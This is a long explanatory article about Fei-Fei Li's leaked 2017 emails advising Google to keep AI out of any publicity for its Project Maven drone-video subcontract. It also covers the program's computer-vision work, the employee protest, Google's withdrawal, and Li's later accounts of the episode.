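# Fei-Fei Li's leaked emails on publicity for Google's Project Maven contract

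## What was Project Maven, and what did Google and Fei-Fei Li have to do with it?

In September 2017, Fei-Fei Li advised colleagues by email to avoid any mention of AI when they announced Google's new contract to work on part of Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone video. Li was then chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud, which sells computing and AI services to organizations. The New York Times published parts of the emails on 30 May 2018, during an employee protest against the contract. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) published more the next day. People still bring up the emails because Li was, and is, one of the most prominent advocates of developing AI for human benefit.

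### The program and its software

Project Maven is the nickname of the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, which Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up by memo on 26 April 2017. The memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), gave the team the broad aim of quickly turning the department's mass of data into usable intelligence. The team's narrower first job was to "augment or automate" the handling of video from tactical and mid-altitude drones in the campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS). Handling here means getting raw footage into a form an analyst can use, working out what it shows, and passing the result to whoever needs it. Work wanted the new tools developed in 90-day sprints. Gregory Allen, an analyst of military AI, wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the team started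 with only six members.

Drones recorded far more video than people could watch. BigDATAwire's *Algorithms Go to War* (2017) reports that analysts spent hours each day looking for threats on screens, which military leaders thought was a poor use of the analysts' skills. Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the team, said at a conference in the summer of 2017 that he hoped one analyst would eventually do twice as much work, perhaps three times as much. The Department of Defense's account of his talk, *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*, put the backlog at millions of hours of video.

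Maven used computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images. People first label the objects in footage, such as trucks and people. A neural network then trains on those examples until it can find similar objects in unlabeled footage. By December 2017, the labelers had worked through about 150,000 images.

Once trained, such a system detects objects in the frame and locates them. It then classifies each object; Cukor's team started with 38 categories, chosen for the fight against ISIS. It can also alert the analyst to look. Tracking links the detections from frame to frame, so that a truck driving across town registers as one truck rather than several hundred. In his memo, Work initially asked for detection, classification and alerts. Tracking appears, described as "limited", in an internal Google timeline that The Intercept obtained.

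Maven has grown far beyond the program Google joined in 2017. It now draws on satellites and many other sensors, and it lists and ranks possible targets for military staff.

### From a marked truck to a target

Whether even the narrow version counted as weapons work depends on what happens after the software marks something. Suppose a drone on an ordinary mission circles for ten hours over a town that ISIS holds. The software draws a box around each vehicle and alerts an analyst when one pulls up outside a house the analyst cares about, so nobody has to watch all ten hours. The analyst checks that the box really contains a truck and notes the time and place. After a week, the notes show the same truck at the same house every evening. That goes into a report for officers, who might keep watching, send a patrol by another road, bomb the truck, or call off a strike because there are children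 in the courtyard.

The software affects which minutes of the ten hours a human sees, and so which trucks get into the report, but it doesn't choose the target or fire at any point in this chain. The analyst may never know about a vehicle the software misses, and somebody has to catch the mistake if it mislabels one.

Officials and critics could both cite the Pentagon's own words. In the same talk, Cukor said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon" and that people and computers together would "increase the ability of weapon systems to detect objects." The Predator, one of the drones that film for the military, can also carry Hellfire missiles, so the same aircraft can serve as both a camera and a weapon system. In his memo, Work did not use the words "target" or "strike," but he promised to "enhance military decision-making," and those decisions were part of a war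 fought largely from the air.

Journalists covering the program mostly connected it to targeting. Shane and Wakabayashi (2018), in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*, wrote that it "could be used to improve the targeting of drone strikes." By the end of May, Simonite (2018), in *Pentagon Will Expand AI Project Prompting Protests at Google*, reported that algorithms trained under Maven were already helping troops identify potential ISIS targets in drone video. Simonite was describing the whole program, though, which included companies other than Google.

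People inside Google disagreed on the same point. Diane Greene, the chief executive of Google Cloud, argued that Maven was not using AI for offensive purposes. Meredith Whittaker, a Google AI researcher and a leader of the opposition, replied that Google could not easily separate harmless uses of the technology from the rest. Boing Boing's *Leaked memos reveal the deep divisions within Google over Pentagon contract* (2018) quotes the Times's account of their debate. Greene's description fits what the software did by itself, but Whittaker was objecting to what would be done with it afterward, where Google would have had little say. The Pentagon's own description of the program supports her on that point.

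### Google's share

Google signed a contract in September 2017 for 18 months of work. Fortune (2018) reported that the deal was part of Greene's push to sell cloud services to the government, a market that Amazon and Microsoft dominated. Google had mostly avoided military work until then, though Eric Schmidt, executive chairman of its parent company, Alphabet, until early 2018, also chaired the Defense Innovation Board. This panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon had an advisory role on Maven.

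Google worked as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, a northern Virginia technology company that held the contract with the Pentagon. The public record of the award therefore named ECS and did not mention Google. Aileen Black, of Google's defense sales team, explained the arrangement to colleagues in the September email thread in which Li offered advice. Black wrote that the terms ruled out press releases unless both sides agreed, and that the Defense Department would say nothing about Google without Google's approval.

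The Intercept (2018) wrote that Google had "sought to conceal the contract" by working through ECS, the lead contractor. Subcontracting is common in defense, so the arrangement alone is weak evidence that Google wanted to hide its role. The publicity terms are stronger evidence because they gave Google a veto over what the Pentagon could disclose. But the Pentagon's silence was not specific to Google, since a spokesperson later told Gizmodo that Maven did not comment on the names of any of its contractors or subcontractors.

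Google's engineers' work in the first months is known mainly from the internal timeline, which The Intercept quoted alongside the emails. In October 2017 Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, Maven's director, visited Google's Advanced Solutions Lab and met 50 members of the team working on the project. According to the timeline, he told them that the Defense Department should never again field anything without AI built in. About a week later, on 27 October, a Google Cloud team went to Beale Air Force Base, a hub for drone pilots, to meet the Air Force data analysts who would be the "end users of our technology" and, from June 2018, its main testers.

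The engineers were also working with the military on the user interface. They focused at first on detecting, classifying and, to a limited extent, tracking "certain classes of objects," and they were considering how to take on "more challenging use-cases," according to the timeline. The passages The Intercept quoted from it don't describe those use cases.

Google's software may not have been in use in the field by the time of the protest. Maven algorithms were reportedly used against ISIS from December 2017, half a year before the user tests Google had planned for June. That suggests the first software in the field came from other contractors, or at least wasn't the product Google was preparing for the analysts at Beale. The dates don't prove this, because a program can put early code into service before formal testing begins.

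### Fei-Fei Li

Li's research had helped make a program like Maven conceivable. She led the creation of ImageNet, a database of labeled photographs that her team published in 2009 with 3.2 million images and later expanded to about 15 million. While most of her colleagues were trying to write better recognition algorithms, Li suspected that the field lacked data, and she hired tens of thousands of online workers to label pictures. In 2012 a neural network from Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto won the annual ImageNet competition by a wide margin, and much of the field adopted the same method. In 2017 Cukor called the state of computer vision "frankly … stunning" and credited several universities, including Stanford. Nothing in his remarks indicates that Maven used ImageNet, and Li had no part in founding the program.

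Li joined Stanford in 2009 and directed its AI laboratory from 2013 to 2018. She spent a sabbatical at Google as a vice president and as Google Cloud's chief scientist for AI and machine learning, which Stanford HAI's *Fei-Fei Li* dates from January 2017 to September 2018. There she led the release of tools that let customers build machine learning systems without writing code, and she became one of the company's public spokespeople on AI. She is now chief scientist at the chipmaker AMD, which bought her company World Labs, according to Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026).

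Her theme in those appearances was what she came to call human-centered AI. She stated it most fully in this period in a New York Times essay of 7 March 2018, which Google republished as *How to make AI that's good for people*. Li set three goals. First, AI should capture more of the depth of human intelligence. She described an algorithm from her lab that captioned a photograph "a man riding a horse" but did not detect that the man and horse were both bronze. Second, AI should enhance people and not replace them, as when software handles routine tasks in an operating room so that the surgeon can concentrate. Third, concern for AI's effect on humans should guide its development at every step.

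Under that third goal, Li warned of lost jobs, bias against underrepresented groups, loss of privacy, and the geopolitical consequences of "a global intelligence race." She asked companies to adopt "ethical AI policies that temper ambition with responsibility." The essay doesn't mention military uses of AI or Google's contract, which had become public the day before. Newspapers often hold such pieces for days or weeks, so the timing may well be a coincidence, and it would be a mistake to read the essay as a reply.

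WIRED reported in its November 2018 profile *Fei-Fei Li's Quest to Make AI Better for Humanity* that Li had not been directly involved in the deal, although the division she worked for was responsible for administering it. The article drew on long interviews with Li, but it stated this as fact without naming a source. The published emails are consistent with this account. In the September thread, Black, from sales, set out the terms of the deal, while Li's published contributions concern how the news would look. They show that she took part in the discussion of publicity as a senior scientist of the division. They don't show that she negotiated the contract, and they leave open what she may have done on the technical side.

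### The contract becomes public

Most Google employees learned of the work in late February or early March 2018, when someone shared information about it on an internal mailing list. Some were outraged that the company was helping with drone surveillance. Others thought it raised ethical questions that Google ought to discuss. Within about a week, on 6 March, Gizmodo published the first report of Google's role, Conger and Cameron's *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*.

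Google immediately confirmed the partnership in a statement to Gizmodo. A spokesperson described the work as a pilot project in which Google supplied open-source programming interfaces for TensorFlow, its machine learning software, to help recognize objects in unclassified data. "The technology flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive uses only," the spokesperson said. Google had signed the contract about six months earlier and said it was still developing "policies and safeguards" for such uses.

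All of that may have been accurate, but it made the job sound smaller than the internal timeline does. Anyone, including the Pentagon, can download open-source software for free, and fifty people, a trip to meet the users and a custom interface go well beyond supplying it. Conger and Cameron wrote that Maven gave the military the ability to track individuals as they came and went from different places, which goes further than the limited object tracking in Google's plans. They were describing the whole program, so the two accounts need not conflict.

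Other outlets added to the story within hours. Vanian (2018), in *Defense Department Is Using Google’s AI Tech to Help With Drone Surveillance*, separately obtained Google's confirmation and gave trucks as an example of what the software was meant to identify. The Intercept (2018) reported that the contract ran through ECS Federal, which explained why nobody outside had noticed it. The September thread did not leak for another twelve weeks.

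## What did the emails say?

Nobody has published the September thread in full. The New York Times printed the first excerpts on 30 May 2018, in "How a Pentagon Contract Became an Identity Crisis for Google," by Scott Shane, Cade Metz and Daisuke Wakabayashi. The Intercept published excerpts on 31 May and Gizmodo on 1 June, and The Intercept added one more line in March 2019. Each outlet chose the sentences that served its story, and only one message has a published date, so the order of the rest is partly inference.

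### An urgent request

Scott Frohman, Google's head of defense and intelligence sales, started the exchange by telling colleagues that Google was about to win a share of Maven and asking for direction on the "burning question" of how to present it to the public. *Google says it will not renew Project Maven* (Morrow, 2018), a World Socialist Web Site article, gives his subject line as "Communications/PR Request—Urgent." The thread also included Li, Aileen Black from defense sales, and members of the communications team. According to the Times, several people offered opinions but mostly deferred to Li. Li and Black wrote nearly all the published lines.

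In an email that Gizmodo published, Frohman called Maven a large government program that would make citizens safer through "faster identification of evils such as violent extreme activities and human rights abuses." Morrow reads this as a euphemism for drone strikes. The quoted words mention neither drones nor AI, and they read like a salesman's draft of a description the public might accept.

Li's reply is the only dated message, and Quartz and Morrow both put it on Sunday, 24 September 2017. She wrote that Google was "close to getting MAVEN," so as far as she knew the deal was not yet final. The Intercept described the thread as a discussion of a "recently inked deal." Both could be right if the exchange ran for several days. Black's summary of the deal mentions a memo of 13 September that she had sent "last week," which places the summary between about 18 September and the end of the month.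 She could have written it just before or just after Li's message.

### Li's advice

Gizmodo printed the longest passage by Li, and SiliconANGLE (2018) reproduces it. Li opened by calling the news "so exciting" and the contract "a great win." She thought Google should do "a good PR" on the Defense Department's work with GCP (Google Cloud Platform), told from a "vanilla cloud technology angle (storage, network, security, etc.)." Vanilla here means the plain services any cloud company sells. In the same sentence she told her colleagues to "avoid at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI." The Times worded her publicity advice slightly differently, reporting that she wanted to publicize Google's share of the contract as "a big win for GCP."

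Li gave several reasons for leaving AI out of the publicity, and different outlets printed different ones. The Times quoted her as writing that weaponized AI was "one of the most sensitized topics of AI — if not THE most." Her next sentence, "This is red meat to the media to find all ways to damage Google," is her best known. The Intercept printed the sentence after it, in which Li reminded her colleagues of Elon Musk's comment about AI "causing WW3." Musk had tweeted early that month that competition between countries for AI superiority would be the most likely cause of a third world war.

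Li also wrote that Google was already "battling with privacy issues" over AI and data. She said she did not know what would happen if the media took up the theme that Google was "secretly building AI weapons or AI technologies to enable weapons" for the defense industry. Google Cloud had spent 2017 promoting "Democratizing AI," which meant making AI tools available to companies without specialists of their own. Li and her boss, Diane Greene, had been talking about "Humanistic AI for enterprise." Li said she would be "super careful to protect these very positive images." She left the final decision to Greene, according to the Times.

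These lines may all come from a single email. After the warning against any mention of AI, the Times quotes the lines about weaponized AI and "red meat", while SiliconANGLE's version of the Gizmodo passage moves on to privacy. Most likely, the two outlets cut the same message in different places. The Intercept's excerpt starts with "red meat", then covers Musk and the fear of a story about secret weapons, which would connect the other two versions. If so, all the public knows of Li's part in the thread comes from one message she wrote on a Sunday, and she may have said more, or something different, in others.

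All of Li's published lines are about publicity. She begins by welcoming the work and doesn't question in any of them whether Google should take it. She mentions weaponized AI as a subject that would attract reporters, but doesn't say whether she thinks Maven is an example of it. She addressed that only in her later statement to the Times.

### Hiding the AI, not the contract

Li advised Google to announce the contract. What she wanted to keep out of the announcement was the AI.

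If Google had followed Li's suggestion, a press release in October 2017 might have said that the Defense Department had chosen Google Cloud for secure storage and computing, with a quote from Greene about trust. Readers would have learned that the Pentagon was now a customer, but not that Google engineers were training software to find objects in drone video.

The cloud angle had some basis in fact, because Maven helped Google sell ordinary storage and networking to the government. Black wrote in the thread that the Pentagon was "really fast tracking" Google's cloud security certification, which she called "priceless." Conger and Cameron noted in their first report on the contract that Amazon and Microsoft already sold cloud services designed to hold secret government data and Google did not.

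The contract was for AI, and Black described the competition to win it as a "5-month long race among AI heavyweights." Other emails that Gizmodo obtained suggest the work went far beyond storage. According to Quartz's summary of the report, Google had pitched a "Google-earth-like" surveillance tool that would let a user click on a building and see everything associated with it. The tool would also have followed vehicles, people and crowds across a whole city in near real time. The pitch doesn't show what Google built. Still, a release about storage and security would have misled people even if every sentence was accurate, because it would have omitted the AI the Pentagon was paying for.

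Early retellings missed this distinction. Business Insider presented the email as a warning that a military AI contract would set off a controversy, and called Li's remarks "prophetic." The article left out her wish to publicize the deal, which the Times had reported the day before. Morrow wrote that the emails showed Google had "conspired to conceal its role in Project Maven from the beginning." He quoted Li's fear of a story about secret weapons, but not the proposal for good PR that Gizmodo had printed a day earlier. The published lines don't fit the impression Business Insider's article could give, that Li was an internal critic of the contract, or the one Morrow's could give, that she helped hide it.

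### Black's case for going first

Black also wanted an announcement, but she expected the whole story to come out whatever Google did. In a passage The Intercept printed, she wrote that Google's involvement "will eventually get out." She expected a leak, and she warned that the public could also use the Freedom of Information Act to obtain federal records of the contracting process. "Wouldn't it be best to have it released on our terms?" she asked. She thought the "buzz" might even help Google. The group had no press plan and agreed that Google should set the "narrative" as quickly as possible.

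Her point was a serious problem for the cloud angle. Records that revealed Google's name would probably also have revealed what the Pentagon had hired it to do. If Google had announced a storage deal, it would then have looked as though it had concealed the AI, and reporters would have had nearly the story Li feared.

But Black also told colleagues in September 2017, "We will call tomorrow to reinforce the need to keep Google under the radar," a line The Intercept published in 2019. The Intercept did not report whom she meant to call, though it linked the remark to her worry about public records requests. Her two statements are compatible if she wanted silence only until Google was ready to speak. She may also have changed her mind, or the sales team may have wanted both good publicity and secrecy without settling on either.

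The records law proved less of a threat than she feared. A reporter for The Intercept requested documents on Google's role, and the Defense Department found 5,000 pages and withheld them all. In a December 2018 memo, a Pentagon official justified this by labeling the material "critical infrastructure security information." The Intercept objected that the law defines that category largely in terms of physical sites, such as pipelines and explosives stores. The decision also kept the Pentagon's side of the publicity question hidden.

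### Why Google announced nothing

Google never made an announcement of any kind, and said nothing publicly about Maven until Gizmodo asked in March 2018.

The contract made it easier for Google to stay silent than to publicize the deal. Black had told the thread that press releases needed "our mutual consent," so Google could not have issued one by itself even if everyone on the thread had agreed on the wording. It is unclear from her phrase whether the other party was ECS Federal, the Pentagon or both. Morrow describes the arrangement as a non-disclosure agreement under which Google had to approve public communications, but leaves out that the other party had to approve them too.

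The published record does not show who, if anyone, decided against an announcement, or why. Greene may have ruled it out, since Li had left the decision to her. ECS or the Pentagon may have refused consent. Or the group, which had no press plan, may have let the matter drop once the contract was signed and work had started.

Later remarks by people in charge don't settle who wanted silence in 2017, or why. Shanahan, who had directed Maven, said in November 2019 that its biggest lesson might be the need for "transparency and a willingness to talk about what each side is trying to achieve." FedScoop's *Google’s departure from Project Maven was a ‘little bit of a canary’* reports that he blamed poor communication by both Google and the Pentagon for the "wild stories" that followed, but doesn't quote him on who had wanted silence. In a 2018 post about its AI Principles, Google wrote that it had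 seen the need for such principles "at the start of considering the contract." That might account for some hesitation about going public, but Google was explaining its new principles, not its earlier silence.

### The money

Black gave the contract's value in the thread: "Total deal $25-$30M, $15M to Google over the next 18 months." Google would therefore receive between half and three-fifths of the total, at a rate of about $10 million a year. She then wrote, "As the program grows expect spend is budgeted at 250 M per year."

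The Intercept read that last figure as Google's expected income, reporting that the company's business development arm expected revenue from military drone AI to rise "from an initial $15 million to an eventual $250 million per year." The next day, it repeated that Google had expected the work to end up "generating $250 million a year." By March 2019, The Intercept (2019) was describing a possible "$250 million annual contract" for Google. Quartz and SiliconANGLE left out "per year" and reported a contract that could grow to $250 million.

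Black's phrase "spend is budgeted" most naturally means what the Pentagon planned to spend on Maven as a whole, rather than Google's revenue, because a customer budgets spending while a supplier forecasts revenue. Google would have had to share that money with other companies, and the emails mention that Amazon's cloud business already had some work related to Maven. The Intercept also compared Google's share over 18 months with a yearly sum for what was probably the entire program. If Google's share of a $250 million program had been the same proportion as its share of the first deal, it would have earned $125 million to $150 million a year. Nobody on the thread is known to have made that calculation.

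The Intercept's reading still has some merit. Black was in sales, she was telling colleagues why the deal mattered, and she mentioned the $250 million directly after Google's own share. She had little reason to mention it unless she expected Google to get a good part of it. She also called the program "directly related" to the Pentagon's plan to move aggressively to the cloud. The Intercept took this to refer to JEDI, a cloud computing contract worth $10 billion over ten years that the Pentagon had announced on 12 September. The emails therefore support the broader claim that Google's sales team saw Maven as the start of something much larger, but not the statement that Google expected $250 million a year from it.

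The program did grow, with the Pentagon giving Maven another $100 million a month after Google's role became public. That money was for the whole program, not just Google, and Black's figure is most naturally read the same way.

At a company meeting after the news broke in March 2018, Greene told employees the contract was for "only" $9 million, according to the Times. Six months earlier, Black had told colleagues it was for $15 million. Greene may have been counting only part of the sum, such as the money the Pentagon had committed by then, but neither she nor Google is known to have explained the difference. The emails don't prove that she had seen the higher figure, since The Intercept doesn't list her among the people on the thread. But she ran the division that had won the contract and would have had other ways of knowing its value.

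## How has Li explained the emails, and how do her critics read them?

Within a month of the leak, Li was taking much of the blame inside Google for a contract that other people had negotiated. Business Insider India's *Google's rock star chief scientist for AI is under fire* (2018) reported that some unnamed current and former employees thought what she wrote in the September thread made her look complicit in the deal. They were more bothered by the contrast with her public work as a well-known advocate of ethical AI. They thought the military contract should have alarmed her, but she seemed to be worrying about how Google would look. Her critics thought this had damaged her credibility as an advocate.

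The article doesn't indicate how many employees felt this way. It also acknowledges that Li's role in winning the contract was unclear, that she did not have the final say, and that Diane Greene had defended the work at several company-wide meetings. But Greene's job was to sell cloud services, while Li had asked companies in her op-ed that March to adopt ethical policies for AI. Employees could therefore accuse Li of inconsistency in a way they couldn't accuse Greene.

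Four weeks earlier, Business Insider had treated Li's email as a far-sighted warning. The Intercept then printed her lines about protecting "very positive images," and the June article quotes them.

### Silence on ethics

Scott Frohman had asked Li how to present the contract to the public, and she told him. Large companies often decide whether to take a job in one meeting and how to announce it in another. A surgeon asked by a hospital's press office how to announce a new heart operation will probably reply with advice on wording, even after months of worrying about the patients. Li could also have raised doubts about Maven in a conversation or an email that no reporter saw.

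Her critics have a better argument than the one based on her silence, though. Li herself brought up both weaponized AI and "Humanistic AI" in the thread, each time as a matter of reputation. Her principle that AI should benefit people might have helped her judge whether Google ought to do this work, but in the lines we have, she uses it only as a reason to keep AI out of the announcement, just after calling the contract "a great win."

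The release about storage that Li suggested would have misled the public, however carefully she had weighed the ethics in private. The emails are weak evidence that she didn't care about the ethics of Maven, but much stronger evidence that she was willing to have Google mislead people about it.

### Her statement to the Times

When the Times published the first excerpts in May 2018, Li told the paper that working to weaponize AI was against her principles. Since she had welcomed the Maven contract, the statement implies she didn't regard it as weapons work. Google publicly took the same view, saying the software flagged images for a human to review. Readers who accept that description will find Li's emails consistent with her principles, but those who share Meredith Whittaker's doubts about separating harmless uses from harmful ones will see a serious conflict.

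Later reporting supports Whittaker's side of that dispute. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book about the program, discussed it in The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* (2026). Many of the military staff she spoke to wanted to save American lives and reduce harm to civilians, and Manson grants that analyzing intelligence is "not offensive" in a narrow sense. But she found that the military intended the AI to help with targeting. When she asked one person whether that included offensive strikes, he said of course it did: "The goal of the intel is to take out high-value targets."

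Manson's findings undermine Google's description of Maven more than they undermine Li's sincerity. Li could have believed what the sales team told her, and Frohman's email described a program that would make citizens safer. But she didn't need inside information to have doubts, because Colonel Drew Cukor's remark that summer about improving weapon systems was on the Pentagon's website.

The statement also doesn't address much of the complaint. The employees quoted by Business Insider India objected to what Li seemed to care about in the emails. Even if Maven was harmless, that doesn't explain why Google should have presented an AI contract as a storage and networking deal.

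### "Fairly innocuous"

Li gave a fuller account to Jessi Hempel for the WIRED profile of November 2018. Hempel wrote that before the outcry Li had considered the technology "fairly innocuous," and that the possibility of it causing an employee revolt hadn't occurred to her. Hempel also quoted Google's description of the technology as "low-res object identification using AI."

Li could think the project was harmless and still expect a bad reaction to it. When her email called weaponized AI perhaps the most sensitive topic in the field, she was writing about how people would react to the topic. The threats in her published lines all come from outside the company: reporters looking for ways to damage Google, Elon Musk's talk of a world war, and the existing arguments over privacy. She never mentions Google's own staff, so she seems to have foreseen a hostile press but not a staff revolt, which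 is close to what Hempel reported.

The technology may have looked unimpressive to an expert in computer vision. Manson told The Verge that Maven's early algorithms were "not very good at identifying anything" and that users found the displays distracting. Li may also have had a narrower idea of an AI weapon than her critics did, picturing killer robots rather than software that draws boxes around trucks. In her memoir, she recalls telling a room of Google engineers and product managers that physics had led to the Manhattan Project and that AI had its own dangers. Her examples were killer robots, mass surveillance and mass unemployment, which she called extreme cases that were unlikely to arrive tomorrow.

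There are two reasons to be careful with this account. Li gave it after months of criticism, when it helped her to have thought the project harmless. And in September 2017 she had already written that she feared a story about "AI technologies to enable weapons," which was the main objection to Maven. She knew how an opponent could describe the project, though by her account she didn't expect her colleagues to oppose it.

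If Li thought the work was innocuous, she could also have suggested that Google describe it publicly, though that might not have helped. In March 2018 Google told Gizmodo roughly what an open announcement would have said, including that the work was non-offensive, and the protest grew anyway. But Google said this only after reporters had found the contract, so the reaction is weak evidence of how people would have responded to the same statement six months earlier.

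Li told Hempel that the reaction was so large because Maven had become "kind of a convergence point" for worries about the growing power of AI and the responsibilities of Silicon Valley. "It wasn't exactly what the thing is," she said. Her explanation has some merit, because 2018 was a bad year for the reputation of technology companies in general. But the employees who signed the petition objected to Maven itself, and they asked for a policy that Google would never build warfare technology.

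Hempel writes that the emails "looked as if" they were meant to help Google avoid embarrassment. That is generous, given that Li had written she would be "super careful" to protect the company's image. Hempel doesn't quote Li on the emails themselves.

### The AI Principles and the return to Stanford

Li's best evidence that she took the ethics seriously is her later work on the AI Principles, the rules on acceptable uses of AI that Google published on 7 June 2018. She wrote them with a group of scientists and executives. She told Hempel that she had been preparing to go back to Stanford but thought it was critical to see the rules through. She compared them to the US Constitution, which Benjamin Franklin supported while admitting it might not be perfect. The day they came out was one of her happiest of the year. Hempel doesn't say which parts Li wrote.

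She also pushed for Google Cloud to bring in Shannon Vallor, a Santa Clara University philosopher who studies the ethics of new technology. Vallor joined as a consulting ethicist that July.

Business Insider India mentioned none of this, although its article appeared three weeks after the AI Principles. A critic could reply that Li's work on the rules came too late to count for much, since about 4,000 employees had already signed the petition and the emails had leaked. Her part in the rules shows that she cared about the ethics of Google's AI by the spring of 2018, but not what she thought the previous September.

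On 10 September 2018 Google announced that Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, would become head of AI at Google Cloud at the end of the year. Li was returning to Stanford. BusinessLIVE's *Fei-Fei Li, Google’s AI maven, returns to academia* (2018) reported that she was leaving "after controversy" over the Pentagon deal. The phrase implies that Maven caused her departure, but the only evidence for this in the article's opening is the order of events.

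Many people had already speculated along those lines. Li's explanation to Hempel in July was that her sabbatical was ending and she didn't want to forfeit her position at Stanford.

The dates support Li's account of her departure. Before it was announced, Business Insider India had found online material showing that Stanford expected her back in the second half of 2018, and a Google spokesperson said that her plans "remain unchanged." In "Pins and Needles in D.C.," the opening chapter of her memoir, Li says her sabbatical lasted 21 months. Stanford says it began in January 2017, so it would have ended around the end of September 2018.

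The dates don't show whether she would have stayed longer without Maven. Until the emails leaked, she had looked like someone Google would try to keep, and Business Insider India suggested that she might stay on as an adviser even after returning to Stanford. If there were talks about such a role, the controversy could have ended them. Hempel thought she sounded tired on the phone that July. Li called the new rules "the light at the end of the tunnel." It seems most likely that the sabbatical determined when she left and Maven made leaving easier.

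### What she has said since

When WIRED asked Li about the fallout again in 2020, she called her time at Google "educational and humbling" and turned to human-centered AI. She was still discussing that theme at the end of 2025, when she told Jany Hejuan Zhao, an entrepreneur interviewing her, that "AI should better serve humanity" during a conversation about Zhao's media startup. Zhao (2025) quotes the remark as encouragement, so it would be unfair to treat it as an answer about military work.

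Still, the theme isn't enough to decide what to do about a contract like Maven. Google said the project's overarching intent was to save lives, and many people would call that serving humanity. The employees who resigned over Maven thought they were defending the same principle.

Li's memoir, *The Worlds I See*, published in November 2023, covers Maven in only a few sentences, which don't mention her emails. In the chapter on her years at Google, she writes that she found herself at the center of a controversy over a Google Cloud contract with the Defense Department, and that after some months the tension spread from the company to the press. The passage comes at the end of a list of scandals at other companies. Facebook faced criticism over the mental health of teenagers, Amazon over wristbands that tracked warehouse workers, and Microsoft over facial recognition. Li had similarly told Hempel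 in 2018 that Maven was part of something larger.

Reviewers were unclear about what had happened. Publishers Weekly's review of *The Worlds I See* (2023) described a contract for facial recognition, which doesn't match other accounts of Maven. The Conversation's reviewer wrote of a "proposed partnership" with the Pentagon, though Google had signed the contract and worked on it for months. These mistakes are easy to make because the chapter contains so little about Maven.

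Li is more open about how exposed she felt. On 7 June 2018, the day Google published its AI Principles, a House committee emailed her an invitation to testify about AI. She was with her mother, who had just had heart surgery, and asked what would happen if the committee thought she was part of the scandal. Her mother told her to defend herself. The hearing was friendly, and two members asked after her mother or sent good wishes. Li writes in the Macmillan extract that she had worried about "being mistaken for some kind of industry insider." She was a Google vice president at the time, and had written as one in the September thread, discussing "our theme" and what the press might do to the company.

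The chapter also contains a possible defense of the emails, though Li doesn't offer it as one. She recalls that as a Google spokesperson she answered to executives, publicists and even lawyers, and that the idea of going off script frightened her. She felt she had spent two years passing on the company's message. Shortly before she left, she put aside the publicity team's talking points and spoke freely to about 700 summer interns. On this view, when she wrote the emails she was a professor doing a corporate job the way she thought it had to be done. But nobody had given her talking points in the September thread. According to the Times, the others mostly deferred to her, and they discussed the message she proposed.

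Li had doubts about the industry while she worked in it. In an extract from the book in The Atlantic, she describes fearing that AI could lead to less oversight, more inequality and even "digital authoritarianism," which was "an awkward thought to process" in Google's corridors. She blamed institutions rather than her well-meaning colleagues. But she was writing five years later, and the one Google meeting she describes in the extract took place in 2018, so the extract is little evidence of what she thought when Google was about to win the contract.

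Near the end of the memoir, Li tells a skeptical student at Stanford why ethics matters to people who build AI. She says journalists, politicians and activists had suddenly begun asking about surveillance, biased algorithms and even AI weapons, and she calls these good questions. In September 2017, she had advised Google to word its announcement so that reporters would have no reason to ask about AI weapons.

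## What part did the emails play in the protest and in Google's retreat?

The protest against Maven began before the emails became public. Google employees had been objecting for about three months when the New York Times published the first excerpts, and by then about a dozen had resigned and nearly 4,000 had signed the petition. But Google announced two days after the leak that it would not renew the contract, so the emails may have affected the timing of that decision.

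| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late February 2018 | Word of Maven spreads inside Google |
| 6 March | Gizmodo reveals Google's role |
| Early April | The petition passes 3,000 signatures |
| 11 April | Diane Greene, Vint Cerf and Meredith Whittaker debate Maven in front of staff |
| 14 May | Gizmodo reports about a dozen resignations |
| 30 and 31 May | The Times and The Intercept publish parts of the September thread |
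| 1 June | Greene tells cloud staff that Google will not renew |
| 7 June | Google publishes its AI Principles |
| March 2019 | The contract ends |

### Three months of protest

The petition's signers asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and adopt a policy against building warfare technology. They made a business argument as well as a moral one. *Google Decides Not to Renew a Military AI Contract* (Hsu, 2018) quotes their warning that Maven could "irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent." Li had also feared for Google's image, but she thought careful publicity could protect it.

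People outside Google joined the protest. The Tech Workers Coalition, a labor group, started its own petition in April and asked IBM and Amazon to refuse Pentagon work too. More than 700 academics signed a letter calling on Google to end the contract.

Greene defended Maven at a company meeting soon after the news broke, but this didn't calm things down much. On 11 April she debated it with Whittaker and Cerf, a Google vice president who had done pioneering work on the internet for the Defense Department. They held the debate three times that day so that employees in different time zones could watch.

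By mid-May some employees had given up on persuading management. Gizmodo (2018) reported that about a dozen were resigning, in the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. Some objected to any military work, and others to using algorithms in work that could get people killed. Several complained that executives had become less open about controversial decisions and less willing to listen. Google had promised staff an update on its ethics policy within a few weeks, but it still hadn't appeared. One employee said the ethical concerns "should have been addressed before we entered this contract."

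Some later accounts overstated the number of resignations. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that dozens of workers had left, but Gizmodo, which had spoken to several of them, reported about twelve.

### The case for the contract

Greene defended Maven by saying the contract was small and not offensive. In April a Google spokesperson added that the technology was "intended to save lives" and to spare people very tedious work. According to the Times, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin argued at a company meeting in late May that it was better for peace if the world's militaries worked with international organizations like Google than if they relied only on nationalistic defense contractors.

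The Times also noted the argument that the work could reduce civilian deaths by improving the analysis of drone video. Before officers bomb a truck, for example, a tired analyst might miss two people standing behind a wall. Software that marks every person in the frame might detect them in time for the officers to call off the strike.

But the same software makes it quicker to find trucks to bomb. If it halved the number of civilians killed per strike and the military then carried out three times as many strikes, more civilians would die. Google's April statement offered no evidence about either effect. Employees who thought the company should stay out of war altogether would have objected whatever the figures were.

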